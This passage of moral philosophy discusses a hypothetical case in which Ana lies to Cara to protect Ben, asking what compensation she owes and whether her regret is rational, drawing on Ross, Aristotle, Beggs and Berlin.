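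Ana should also make up for what the lie cost Cara. Suppose Cara loses £600 when Ben leaves the project, but had already spent £400 of it before she asked about him. Ana is then responsible for at most £200, because Cara would have lost the rest anyway. If paying Cara now would expose Ben, Ana can start by taking on some of his work. Ross treats repairing the wrongs we have done as a duty in its own right. He also thinks that when we rightly break a promise to help someone, we still have a duty to make it up to the person we promised.

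It may seem irrational for Ana to regret a choice that she would make again. An Aristotelian might take regret as a sign that she isn't fully virtuous. Aristotle distinguishes the virtuous person from the merely strong-willed one, who acts well but, as Badhwar puts it, "without pleasure", because her feelings conflict with her judgement. According to Byerly, Miller similarly holds that someone who has to fight a strong and unworthy desire to distort the facts isn't yet fully honest.

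But Ana's regret needn't conflict with her judgement. If she is sorry that Cara planned a summer around a falsehood, her feelings agree with her belief that this was bad for Cara. Her feelings would conflict with her judgement only if she wished she had told Cara the truth. Ross says we feel compunction in such cases, not shame or repentance. In *The Moral Virtue of Doublemindedness*, Beggs similarly describes a settled ability to act well while morally conflicted. Beggs holds that such action still involves moral loss, but thinks this is consistent with the unity of the virtues.

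The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, whom Lott quotes, went further and thought that "every choice may entail an irreparable loss" because some great goods can't exist together. Ana can regret the lie without accepting this. Lott compares the young writer to a wolf that bites off its own leg to escape a trap, which is the best thing it can do but still leaves it without a leg.

Regret can also mislead Ana. If she feels bad enough about lying to Cara, she may want to confess just to feel better, while the people who would attack Ben are still looking for someone to blame. Confessing then would expose Ben, and she would still have deceived Cara.
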